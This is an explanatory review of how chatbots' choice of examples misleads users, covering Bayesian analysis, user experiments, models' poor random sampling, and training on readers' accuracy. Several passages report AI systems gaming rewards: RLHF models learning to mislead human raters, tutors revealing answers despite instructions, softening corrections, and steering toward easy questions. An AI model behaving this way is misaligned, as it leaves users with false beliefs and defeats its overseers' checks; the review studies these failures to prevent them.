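Suppose a diet works for either 80 percent of people or 20 percent, and a user is 70 percent sure of the higher rate. The user tells the chatbot one of the two rates, choosing the higher one 70 percent of the time. The chatbot then tells a story as if that guess were true, so the story is a success 80 percent of the time after a guess of 80 percent and 20 percent of the time after a guess of 20 percent. The user treats the story as a random case and updates their belief using Bayes' theorem.

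The chatbot tells a success story 62 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), which raises the user's belief in the higher rate to 90 percent. Otherwise it tells a failure story, which lowers that belief to 37 percent. On average, the belief stays at 70 percent, where it started. The diet's real success rate doesn't affect this calculation. If the diet works for only 20 percent of people, a story drawn at random from real dieters would lower the belief to 48 percent on average.

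The general proof takes one line. Let d₀ be what the user had already seen, d₁ the chatbot's new example and h any hypothesis. The user's average belief in h after seeing the example is

Σ [p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) / p(d₁ | d₀)] × p(d₁ | d₀) = p(h | d₀)

where the sum runs over every example the chatbot might show. The part in square brackets is the user's new belief, according to Bayes' theorem. The factor after it is how often the chatbot shows that example. Because users state guesses in proportion to their beliefs, the chatbot shows each example exactly as often as the user expects to see it. The two copies of p(d₁ | d₀) therefore cancel, and the user's original belief is all that remains.

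Individual users' beliefs end up different from the average. Suppose the chatbot tells a user ten stories, all based on the same guess by that user. A user who guessed 80 percent will typically hear eight successes and two failures, and become more than 99.9 percent sure of the higher rate. A user who guessed 20 percent will typically hear the reverse and become just as sure of the lower rate. After enough stories, about 70 of every 100 such users are nearly certain of the higher rate and the other 30 of the lower one, whichever is correct.

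All this depends on the user being wrong about how the stories were sampled. A user who knew that they were chosen based on the user's own guess would learn nothing from them and stay at 70 percent.

### The number puzzle

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people, using a version of the three-number puzzle that Jhaveri and colleagues gave to language models. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be right. GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but 2-4-6 also fits narrower guesses such as "rises by two".

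| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| From a prepared list of random even-number sequences | 29.5% |
| To contradict the participant's guess, such as 2-8-14 for "rises by two" | 14.1% |
| No instruction about sequences, but told to praise the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| To fit the participant's guess, such as 8-10-12 for "rises by two" | 8.4% |
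| The chatbot's default behaviour | 5.9% |

Participants' confidence rose by an average of 9.5 points out of 100 when the sequences fitted their guesses, and by 5.4 points with the default chatbot. It fell by 20.6 points when the sequences contradicted their guesses and by 56.8 points when they were random. Most participants were wrong, so a fall was usually appropriate. Even among those who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points when the sequences fitted their guesses.

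Random sequences may have worked better than deliberate counterexamples because they ruled out more wrong guesses at once. The sequence 2-8-14 contradicts "rises by two" but still fits "rises by equal steps". Three random even numbers will usually contradict both.

Batista and Griffiths had not planned to compare random sequences with the default chatbot. But the gap was 23.6 points, with a confidence interval from 13.2 to 34.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. There is weaker evidence that contradicting a guess helps more than confirming it, because the difference in discovery rates between those two was not statistically significant.

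Uneven dropout may have inflated the discovery rate for random sequences. In that group, 16.1 percent of participants never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 percent of those whose sequences fitted their guesses. Perhaps the most confused participants gave up. If the same 16.1 percent also gave no final guess, and all of them would have been wrong, the discovery rate would fall from 29.5 to about 25 percent, still four times the rate with the default chatbot.

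The random sequences all came from the set that fit the rule, just as the earlier draws all came from a file of successes, so the result doesn't show whether random cases help people judge how common something is.

No group learned how the chatbot chose its sequences. The experiment therefore shows how much harm the selection did, but not whether a label such as "I chose this sequence because it fits your guess" would have prevented it.

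### The case for choosing examples

Learning from random examples can be slow. In the rectangle game described earlier, a teacher can show the learner the whole rectangle by marking two opposite corners. On average, two random points inside the rectangle span a ninth of its area, and it takes 38 to span 90 percent.

The shortcut works only if learners know that someone chose the points to help them. *Pedagogical learning* (Ouyang and Frank, 2017) reports that people did worse in the rectangle game when they got helpful points but believed they were random.

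Ouyang and Frank then studied how people teach something more complicated. They asked 39 people to write examples that would teach a friend four rules about strings of text, such as "exactly five digits". The teachers gave between 1 and 13 examples for each rule. They often followed a string that fitted the rule with a near miss, such as 12345 and then 1234, which shows where the rule stops applying. Random strings would seldom do this, because only about one in 600 random five-character strings of lower-case letters and digits is all digits.

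Ouyang and Frank measured how much it helps a learner to know that a teacher chose the examples. They gave example strings to two computer programs, each of which had to pick the right rule from three candidates. One program treated the strings as if they had been picked without regard to the rule, while the other assumed that a teacher had chosen them to help. In one favourable setting, the probability of the right answer was 25 percent for the first program and 80 percent for the second. The gap was smaller in other settings, and at worst the two did equally well. Human learners may gain less, because these programs had very few rules to consider. But the result suggests that a label like "I chose these examples to show where the rule stops applying" can help people learn, as well as protect them from a wrong conclusion.

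A learner can also make the opposite mistake, described earlier, of assuming that random examples were chosen to teach. Someone who assumes that two random points are opposite corners of the rectangle will draw a rectangle with a ninth of the true area, on average. An AI that shows random cases should therefore label them too, for example "Picked at random, so details they share may be a coincidence."

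### Can a language model draw a random sample?

Language models are bad at producing random samples, so a developer can't get representative cases just by asking for them. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78 percent of cases. When they told it to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, it answered A every time. If it treated a diet with a 70 percent success rate the same way, five separate requests for a random dieter would produce five successes, which five random draws would do only 17 percent of the time.

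GPT-4o is an old model, but *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports similar failures in newer ones, including Gemini 3.0 Pro. *PRISM* (October 2026) still describes trained chat models as concentrating on a small set of familiar answers, a problem called mode collapse.

Much of the problem arises in the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Jang and colleagues measured the share of a model's answers that would have to change to match the requested proportions. For the open model OLMo-2, this share was 24 percent before that training and rose at each of three later stages, to 44 percent. A Mistral model also got worse, although its published training included no stage based on people's preferences, so training on preferences is not the only cause.

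Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verbalized Sampling* how preferences contribute. They examined 6,874 pairs of answers in which raters had judged both answers equally correct. The raters tended to find the more conventional answer more helpful. When two answers are equally good, training on such ratings turns each one's original probability p into a new one proportional to p^γ, where

γ = 1 + α/β

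Here α measures how strongly raters favour familiar text, and β measures how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, then γ is 6. A model that originally gave one answer 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent will then give the more common one 92 percent of the time. Rewarding a model for approval can therefore narrow its choice of examples even if raters don't favour flattery.

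As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which asks the model for several answers together with their probabilities. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered 66.8 percent of the original model's diversity. The gain may not come from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports tests in which the method did about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for all the answers.

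Varied answers aren't necessarily representative ones. In an illustration from *Verbalized Sampling*, a model asked to name a US state gives California a probability of 25 percent and Alaska 17 percent. Alaska would get 2 percent if every state were equally likely, and about 0.2 percent if the chances followed population.

Models are better at describing proportions than at reproducing them one answer at a time. Jang and colleagues compared both methods on 100 questions from American opinion surveys. When GPT-4o played one respondent after another, 46 percent of the answers would have had to change to match the real survey. The figure fell to 22 percent when it estimated the proportions directly, which is much better but still too inaccurate to replace real data. The title of *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) suggests that further training may also help.

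### The pull towards the ideal

Models also favour cases that are better than average. In *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 three separate questions about each of 500 topics. For television, they asked how many hours a day people watch on average, how many would be ideal, and how many a person watches. In an early test, the model gave 3.5 hours as the average and 2 as the ideal. When asked for one spontaneous number, it gave 2.5, which falls between the two.

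The single number fell on the ideal side of the average for 304 of the 444 topics with usable answers, or 68 percent. When Sivaprasad and colleagues had the model act as a doctor and estimate recovery times for 35 sets of symptoms, its estimate fell on the ideal side of its own average for 26 of them. The ideal was usually a faster recovery. The effect generally grew with model size, and it was stronger in versions trained to follow instructions than in the raw ones.

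The model supplied all three numbers, so lack of knowledge can't explain the gap. It gave one figure for the average and a rosier one when asked for a single case. If that carries over to diets, a request for "a typical dieter" will tend to produce someone who did better than the model's estimate of the average. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Asking the model to correct itself may not be enough. *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), a summary of the same research, reports that prompts of this kind didn't fully remove the bias.

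### Drawing from real records

A more reliable method is to have ordinary software draw the cases from real records with a random number generator and have the model only describe them, as with the base rates discussed earlier. The developer must decide in advance how many cases to show and whose records are eligible.

The system must also keep the first sample it draws. Suppose the diet works for 20 percent of people. Only about 6 percent of random samples of five contain three or more successes, but a system that draws ten samples and keeps the most favourable has a 45 percent chance of getting at least three successes in the sample it keeps. A user who keeps pressing "try again" creates the same bias. To let auditors check for this, the system can store the random number generator's seed, the starting number that determines all its picks.

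A small random sample can miss one outcome entirely. If 20 percent of cases succeed, an AI can avoid this by randomly drawing one success and four failures.

### "Uncurated" and "best of ten tries"

Machine-learning researchers face a similar choice when they publish examples of what a model can do. In an early case, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced the language model GPT-2 with "hand-chosen" samples, and admitted in a footnote to "some meta-cherry-picking". It reported that getting a good sample took a few tries, and that about half of the attempts on familiar topics were reasonable. OpenAI also released 500 random samples, some of which a commenter on the forum Tildes found "definitely not nearly as good". Three months later, OpenAI published about 250,000 outputs for each version and setting of the model.

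The number of tries matters because even a poor model may produce a good sample if it has enough of them. Suppose one model writes a good page half the time and another does so one time in ten. In ten tries, the better model will almost certainly write at least one good page, but the worse one also has a 65 percent chance of doing so. A good page labelled "best of ten tries" is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely to come from the better model as from the worse one, compared with five times as likely for a good page from a single try.

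Without labels saying how samples were chosen, readers may suspect everyone of cherry-picking. *Large Scale Qualitative Evaluation of Generative Image Model Outputs* (2023) found that researchers assume their colleagues publish only the best images, and noted that relatively few had released large uncurated sets. An honest random sample without a label then draws the same suspicion as the honest small trials in Gao's analysis.

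*Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) is a good example of how to label samples. It explains that software picked every sample at random from a fixed set of 1,024, that nobody inspected or filtered them, and that formatting errors remain as the models produced them. This tells readers the size of the pool, how the samples were selected and what happened to them afterwards, whereas "uncurated" alone covers only part of this.

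The word "uncurated" would be risky in a chatbot's answer. Researchers want to judge the model, and an uncurated sample of its output represents the model. But a user who sees "five uncurated dieters" will assume that they represent people on the diet, even if the model made them up. A chatbot's label should name the source instead, for example "five people picked at random from the 300 the clinic could trace".

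### Three policies

| Policy | Questions it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Representative by default | "Does this diet work?" "What do guests think of this hotel?" "Am I right that coffee is bad for me?" | Rare but important cases may not appear |
| Curated, with a label | "How do I plan meals on this diet?" "What is the worst that could happen?" "Show me some good opening lines" | Readers may still take the examples as typical |
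| Both side by side | "Should I start this diet?" "Should I have this operation?" | Vivid chosen cases may outweigh the representative ones |

A representative sample protects readers who ignore labels, because they can correctly treat it as a random sample. This matters because many people in the experiments described earlier neglected selection even when they knew about it. But the sample must not depend on what the user expects to find. Batista and Griffiths cite research by Leung and Urminsky showing that people often search for phrases like "caffeine health risks" rather than "caffeine health effects", and don't realise that this biases the results. An AI that gets the slanted question should search for the neutral one. It should also warn about any rare and serious danger that a small sample would probably miss.

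Curating examples and labelling them as curated works well when frequency hardly matters to the question. A person learning to plan meals needs varied, clear examples, and loses little by forgetting that the AI chose them. In creative work, as Batista and Griffiths note, it is often right to match what the user has in mind. But a label does little to protect users when the examples bear on how often something happens. In the FTC's study of weight-loss ads, "Results not typical" hardly changed how much weight people expected to lose.

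Some decisions require both representative and curated examples. Someone deciding whether to start a diet needs to know how often it works and what following it is like. The AI could give the success rate and a random sample first, then a separate set of examples under a heading such as "Chosen to show how people managed it". The second set could describe meals and routines without mentioning weight, because a single story can shift opinions even when readers also see the full success rate, as Jamie's did. Two sets take longer to read, so showing both makes most sense for decisions that are expensive or hard to reverse.

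An AI often can't tell whether a user wants evidence or inspiration. "Tell me about people who tried this diet" could be a request for either. Representative cases are the safer default when the purpose is unclear. A user who wanted inspiration will notice that the stories are unhelpful and can ask for better ones, but a user who wanted evidence and was shown only successes may see nothing wrong and go away misinformed.

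## Can a model be trained on what the learner later gets right?

Developers can train a model on how accurate people are after reading its answers. In several experiments, this or similar training helped people more than training on approval did. The tasks were narrow, such as trivia, shopping and spotting AI-written text. None of the experiments tested whether readers discount selected examples, so the case for using such training against selection neglect is still partly theoretical.

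Requiring labels, base rates, counterexamples or random samples means setting rules in advance for what the model shows readers. A model can instead be trained on how accurate readers' beliefs are afterwards, so that any mixture of facts, stories and warnings can earn the reward if it brings readers closer to the truth.

### Scoring the reader's belief

Unlike an approval reward, a learner-accuracy reward depends on what the reader believes after reading an answer:

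expected score = E[S(b(a), y)]

Here b(a) is the probability the reader gives an event after reading answer a, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. S is a scoring rule, a formula that compares b(a) with y, and E is the average over readers, questions and outcomes.

A scoring rule is proper if no belief scores better on average than the true probability. The Brier score used earlier, here (b − y)², is proper, and lower scores are better. Suppose a diet works for 20 percent of people, and the reader must forecast whether a randomly chosen dieter will succeed.

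| What the reader saw | Belief in success | Score if the dieter succeeds | Score if the dieter fails | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success stories | 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Typical figures | 25% | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.1625 |
| Best possible answer | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

If θ is the true rate, the expected score is θ(1 − θ) + (b − θ)². The first term, 0.16 here, comes from chance, and no answer can remove it. The second term is the reader's squared error, which is 0.36 after the stories and 0.0025 after the figures.

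Squaring the gap between belief and outcome matters because training on the plain gap would reward the model most for convincing people that the diet never works. A reader who correctly believed it had a 20 percent chance of working would have an average gap of 0.32, while one who believed it had no chance would have an average gap of 0.20.

Training on approval could still favour the stories if readers like them better. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured a similar conflict in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training on approval. After training, people approved of the model's answers more often, but the answers were not necessarily more correct. On one question-answering task, the share of answers that people misjudged rose from 42.9 to 58.5 percent.

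### Rewarding text for a reader's forecasts

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, turned the learner-accuracy objective into a training method:

1. They took a trivia question with a known answer and turned it into an open request for a paragraph on the subject.
2. A small open model, Llama 2 7B, wrote many paragraphs in reply. Another model merged them into one that gave each claim a confidence based on how often it appeared. If 90 percent of the drafts named one band and 5 percent another, the merged paragraph reflected those odds.
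3. Llama learned to write in the style of the merged paragraphs, and then wrote new ones.
4. A simulated reader saw a new paragraph and the original question, and gave each possible answer a probability.
5. Llama earned the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer. This rule is also proper, and it penalises confident mistakes heavily. A reader who gives the right answer 60 percent earns the model −0.51, and one who gives it 10 percent earns it −2.30.

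Band and colleagues then tested the model on human readers, asking them to ignore what they already knew. Their forecasts were at least as accurate as those of people who read paragraphs from a model rewarded for factual correctness, and they were better calibrated. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, answers given a 70 percent chance are right 70 percent of the time. The improvement carried over to science questions and biographies, but those tests used only simulated readers. Many of the model's confidence statements were plain percentages, which are much easier to interpret than a set of five stories.

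*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses a related method, which scores the confidence a model states in its own answer. That would not be enough here, because a chatbot could state the correct figure of 20 percent and still surround it with success stories that leave readers expecting much more, as the weight-loss ads did. Scoring what readers believe would show that they were misled.

### Asking for feedback after the consequences

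Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, kept the satisfaction rating but collected it later. Their chatbot advised shoppers on products whose features only the chatbot could see. In ordinary RLHF, shoppers rate the conversation when it ends, when a false promise still pleases them because they don't yet know it is false. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a simulated shopper first decides what to buy. A language model then simulates the outcome, such as finding out that the new television lacks the required 8K resolution, and the shopper gives feedback after that.

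The chatbot's claims can raise a shopper's expectations, but they can't change the simulated television, so exaggeration doesn't make the outcome look any better. Errors in the simulation do add noise to the feedback.

Liang and colleagues tested the method by giving 200 people a shopping task with a set requirement. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained on hindsight.

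| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Usefulness was −1 for a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid. The first row shows that participants rated the two chatbots almost equally before they saw the outcome, which is why ordinary ratings don't reveal the problem.

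The method still rewards approval, though from better-informed people. Participants who bought nothing never learned whether they had missed a good product, so a chatbot that frightened them out of a sensible purchase would not have been penalized. Participants also shopped to meet assigned requirements, not their own.

### Training on beliefs and decisions

Later work has moved closer to scoring what people believe or do. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measures "belief misalignment", the distance between a listener's beliefs and the facts. In one scenario, a seller describes a house to a buyer, and the measure covers every relevant feature, including any the seller leaves out. This measure matched human judgments of deception better than existing ones, such as counting false statements. Training models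 against deception over whole conversations reduced deception by 77.6 percent compared with other instruction-tuned models. However, the listeners were language models, so the result doesn't show that people would end up with more accurate beliefs.

*ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model for pointing out evidence that a decision-maker was likely to miss. The reward measured how much the evidence would improve the choices of an ideal decision-maker who had already seen someone else's recommendation. The model earned nothing for evidence that did not appear in the source text. In a test, 232 people each judged whether 28 conversations were toxic. They were right 60.9 percent of the time with the model's help and 49.8 percent with the recommendation alone. Direct predictions from another trained model contained more useful information in theory, but people who saw them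 were right only 48.2 percent of the time, so information that would help an ideal decision-maker may not help real people.

The closest successor to linguistic calibration, *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), used real people's decisions as training data. Volunteers judged whether social media posts came from a person or an AI, and each post came with hints about what to look for. A small program learned from 21,263 judgments to predict how people would respond to a given post and set of hints. The model Qwen 3.6 then wrote new hints and received higher rewards for those that the program predicted would lead people to the right answer.

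These hints are an example of selection among true facts. One AI-written post contained the phrase "pumped but pretty nervous too". A hint about "neatly balanced emotional contrasts" suggests a machine wrote it, while a hint about informal words like "pumped" and "nervous" suggests a person did, and the post has both features. When an AI judge picked the hints it preferred for AI-written posts, they suggested a human author more than 83 percent of the time.

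In a randomised test with 693 people, those who read hints from a model trained on human decisions were right an estimated 63.7 percent of the time. The estimate was 51.0 percent, close to guessing, for hints from a model trained on the AI judge's preferences, and 55.1 percent for hints from a model trained on simulated decisions instead of human ones.

### Would such a model still need labels?

Readers who see a label still have to correct for the selection themselves. A model trained on their accuracy can make the correction for them, because it gets a higher reward when it takes their assumptions into account.

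The mathematics connects this training to the helpful teacher in Shafto and colleagues' model. Suppose the model knows the correct hypothesis h and earns the logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to it. As before, let β measure how strongly training keeps the model close to its original habits, P₀. At the optimum, the model shows a set of examples d with probability

P(d) ∝ P₀(d) × P_learner(h | d)^(1/β)

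Apart from P₀, this is the teacher's rule with α = 1/β. Training on approval gives the same formula, but with e^(rating/β) as the last factor.

But a model that allows for readers' assumptions won't necessarily show a fair sample. Suppose readers start out thinking every success rate is equally likely, and treat any five stories as random. They will expect a success rate of 86 percent after seeing five successes, 29 percent after one success and four failures, and 14 percent after five failures. If the true rate is 20 percent, showing five failures gives them the most accurate estimate, with an expected Brier score of 0.163, against 0.167 for the representative sample of one success and four failures. The reward would therefore favour showing five failures, and readers who found out could reasonably object.

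The choice would also backfire with readers who already suspect the chatbot of picking failures. Stating that about 20 in 100 people succeed works for both groups, so training on a mixture of readers should favour stating the rate. Such a model might need fewer warnings, but people auditing it would still need to know how it selects examples. Nobody seems to have compared a model trained this way with an ordinary one that carries a label.

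### Questions without an answer key

Scoring a reader's belief requires knowing the correct answer, and some questions, such as whether losing weight is worth giving up bread, don't have one. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that developers who train for long-term benefits must state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by which values. Otherwise, the training could impose the developer's idea of a good life on the user.

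Other questions have an answer that nobody has checked. Developers could use the judgment of experts or other models instead, but the model's own answer might influence that judgment. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, analyses this problem for paid advisers, and argues that advice should influence the decision but not the answer key used to score it. An adviser still has reason to be faithful if

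γ > D + 2Lε

where γ is how much more the adviser expects to earn from faithful advice when the key is independent, and D is what the adviser could gain from swaying the decision. L is how strongly the payment depends on the key, and ε is how far the advice can shift the key. If payments run from 0 to 1, so that L is 1, and the advice can shift the key's probabilities by 5 percentage points, faithful advice must be worth more than 0.10 even to an adviser with no stake in the decision. Larger payments can outweigh an interest in the decision, but they can't fix an influenced key, because they raise γ and L together.

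### Late and noisy outcomes

A dieter's result may take a year to arrive. *Position* (2026) points out that developers can collect ratings of single conversations cheaply but rarely measure longer-term outcomes. Results from individual people are also noisy. Results from fewer than ten dieters would usually show that a belief of 20 percent scores better than one of 80 percent, but showing that it scores better than one of 25 percent would take about 1,000. Developers can avoid the wait by having readers forecast past cases whose results are already recorded.

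Even a proper scoring rule can fail in training. Many developers have the model write several answers to the same question and reward each answer according to how its score compares with the others. They often divide the differences by the spread of the scores, and *AlphaBet* (2026) explains how this can distort the target. Suppose 20 percent of dieters succeed, and one answer leads readers to estimate 20 percent while another leads them to estimate 10 percent. When a dieter fails, which happens four times in five, the second answer scores better by 0.03. When a dieter succeeds, the first scores better by 0.17, which is enough to put it ahead on average. But with only two answers, dividing by the spread gives the better one the same reward however large its lead. The second answer scores better more often, so training pushes readers' estimates too low. Guo and colleagues left out the division.

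The choice of proper scoring rule also matters. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) used five rules to train models to make forecasts. The model trained on the Brier score got the best Brier score, but the one trained on the logarithmic rule was better calibrated.

### Easy questions and predictable choices

If the conversation determines which questions the reader later faces, the model can improve its score by steering towards easy ones. The best possible Brier score is 0.16 for predicting whether a diet will work when it works 20 percent of the time, but about 0.01 for predicting an event that is 99 percent certain. A chatbot could therefore score better by turning the conversation from whether the diet works to whether it includes vegetables.

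The model could also influence the outcome. Band and colleagues assume that the true answer doesn't depend on what the model writes, which is reasonable for trivia. But a chatbot that predicts a reader's failure may discourage the reader enough to make the prediction come true. Della Penna cites work by Hudson showing that an adviser rewarded for accuracy may steer people towards actions with predictable results. To prevent both problems, developers can choose the test questions before the model writes its answer, and base them on other people's recorded outcomes.

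The mix of questions still affects what the model learns. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) chose example images by their effect on a simulated learner. People used these examples, along with maps of what an image classifier had focused on, to predict how it would label new pictures. Their success rate rose from 49.8 to 55.0 percent. They got better at predicting the classifier's mistakes (from 32.5 to 44.0 percent) but worse at predicting its correct labels (from 85.3 to 78.9 percent). The classifier got two-thirds of the test pictures wrong. At the same rates, the help would have lowered overall success if the classifier had been right more than about 64 percent of the time.

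### Right answers without understanding

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) rewarded a model when a simulated listener accepted its correct answers and rejected its wrong ones. The listener couldn't see the answers, so it had to judge mainly by how confident the model sounded. The model learned to hedge when unsure and to sound authoritative when right. Human listeners then accepted 47 percent fewer wrong answers, without rejecting significantly more correct ones. This training usefully teaches people when to believe the model, but it doesn't teach them to judge the evidence, because a reader can score perfectly by trusting a model that happens to be right.

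The hints about AI-written posts may work in a similar way. Qwen 3.6 was right 76.4 percent of the time when it took the participant's role, so it could often recognise AI writing. Its hints could not state a verdict, but their wording could still suggest one. Every group in the final experiment saw hints, so we can't tell whether anyone became better at judging posts without them. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers have seldom varied the persuasiveness of explanations to see how it affects people's decisions.

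Developers could reduce the reward a model gets for persuasion by testing readers on new cases once they can no longer see the model's answer. They could show someone who has read about the diet five success stories about a different diet, explain the rule that selected them, and ask how often that diet works. A reader who had only memorised "20 percent" would do badly. The tests should also include questions the model gets wrong, because a reader who understands the evidence has some chance of noticing the mistake.

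## Can simulated students stand in for real learners in training?

Simulated students can help to train AI tutors, but gains measured on them have sometimes disappeared when the tutors were tested with real people. Simulated students are an especially doubtful substitute when the lesson consists of selected examples, because nobody seems to have checked whether they make the same assumptions as people about how the examples were chosen.

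Developers use simulated students because training a model by rewarding it for its learners' accuracy requires many learners. In the first experiment below, a single pass through the training problems requires 80,000 conversations. Using a language model as the student in all of them costs far less than recruiting people.

### The training loop

Tutors of this kind learn by reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model so that high-scoring ones become more likely. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, used it to turn a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, into a mathematics tutor. The loop has five steps:

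1. The tutor gets a problem that the simulated student, another small model called Llama 3.1 8B, solves between 1 and 60 percent of the time without help.
2. Tutor and student exchange up to 16 messages.
3. The student answers the problem several times. The share of correct answers is the solve rate.
4. A judge model checks whether the tutor gave away the answer and whether it was helpful.
5. After eight conversations about the same problem, training makes the tutor more likely to write what it wrote in the better-scoring ones.

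The reward for a conversation is

reward = solve rate − λ × (1 if the judge objects, 0 otherwise)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The student model itself never changes. It starts every conversation with the same knowledge, and "learns" only by having the conversation in front of it when it takes the test.

| Tutor | Rise in the student's solve rate | Conversations in which the tutor gave away the answer |
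|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained with no penalty (λ = 0) | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

With no penalty, the tutor learned to supply the answer, since that was the easiest way to get a correct one from a student. Tutors trained with little or no penalty also gave away parts of the answer, for example by asking "2+3=?", even when their instructions forbade it.

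*ClinTutor-R1* (2025) reports the same problem with its system for teaching groups of clinical students. When the reward emphasised whether the group reached the right diagnosis, the tutor revealed the diagnosis too early. Rewards for friendliness had a different side effect, making the tutor soften or avoid corrections when a student drew a dangerous conclusion.

Giving the answer is fine when someone only wants a fact, such as how often a diet works, but not when the aim is to teach a skill. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring whether students have learned a skill would require testing them later to see if they can apply it elsewhere.

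### Easier questions

A tutor can also raise its score by asking easier questions. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) rewarded a tutor for both the predicted chance that the student's next reply would be correct and GPT-4o's rating of its teaching. The predicted chance averaged 65 percent for the trained tutor's messages, 49 percent for GPT-4o's and 45 percent for human tutors'.

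In one example, a student is confused about the profit on strawberries that cost $50 a dozen and sell for $30 a half dozen. GPT-4o worked out half the solution and asked for the total profit. The trained tutor asked, "how much is $50 divided by 2?" That may well be good teaching, since a confused student needs small steps. But a reward based on the next reply can't distinguish a useful step from a question that almost anyone could answer.

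The predictions came from a program whose accuracy had been measured on conversations in which GPT-3.5 played the student, so it was good at predicting how a language model behaves when pretending to be a student. No real students used the tutor, but two university students ranked messages by how likely each was to get a correct reply. They favoured the trained tutor's messages on average, but their rankings hardly agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement) or with the program's (0.08).

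### Simulators that know too much or learn too easily

A language model that can discuss fractions usually knows how to add them, so it is poor at imitating a student who doesn't. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the "competence paradox" and proposes that developers specify exactly what a simulated student knows. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

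In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to solve the problem by training simulators on real people's mistakes. They first trained a small model on the pooled records of many learners, then adapted a copy to each individual. For chess, they trained the shared model on 100,000 records from 100 players on the website Lichess, then adapted copies to 30 other players using 1,000 records from each. They built similar simulators of people learning English and mathematics.

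The chess simulators predicted a player's actual move 51 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for GPT-5.4 when prompted to imitate the same player. After reading advice about a bad move, the simulators switched to the best move 91 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 72 percent of the time.

The 91 percent is harder to interpret. The Lichess records show which moves people made, but not how they would have responded to advice, because they received none. Language models wrote the advice afterwards, and a simulator scored a point if it chose the move that a chess program rated best. A student who understood every hint immediately would score 100 percent, so the score can't reveal a simulator that learns too easily. Even when the advice was only leading questions, the simulators found the best move 76 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues argue that a tutor mainly needs to know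 whether its advice leads to the right answer, and that recording how real students respond to each piece of advice would be expensive.

The scores can also be unstable. On one set of 315 mathematics records, the same simulator scored 57 percent on the first run and 95 percent on the second. Yang and colleagues attribute this to small rounding differences that change borderline answers, and report stable results on the full set of 879 records.

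### The chess tutor

Yang and colleagues then used their pooled chess simulator to train a tutor. The tutor wrote advice about a real player's bad move, the simulator chose a new move, and the reward depended on how much better the new move was. They trained another tutor with GPT-5.4 as the student. Eight competitive players rated the advice without knowing which tutor had written it.

| Tutor's training | Advice without a seriously misleading error | Teaching quality (1 to 5) | Fit for a student who learns best from questions (1 to 5) |
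|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim as the student | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student was less accurate than the tutor without reinforcement learning. One possible reason is that the reward depended only on the student's new move, so a false statement about the board didn't lower the reward if the student still found a good move. But the difference was only three ratings out of 74 and could be due to chance. It was larger among the three strongest players, who found 56.7 percent of the advice from the tutor trained with GPT-5.4 free of serious errors, compared with 70 percent for the tutor without reinforcement learning.

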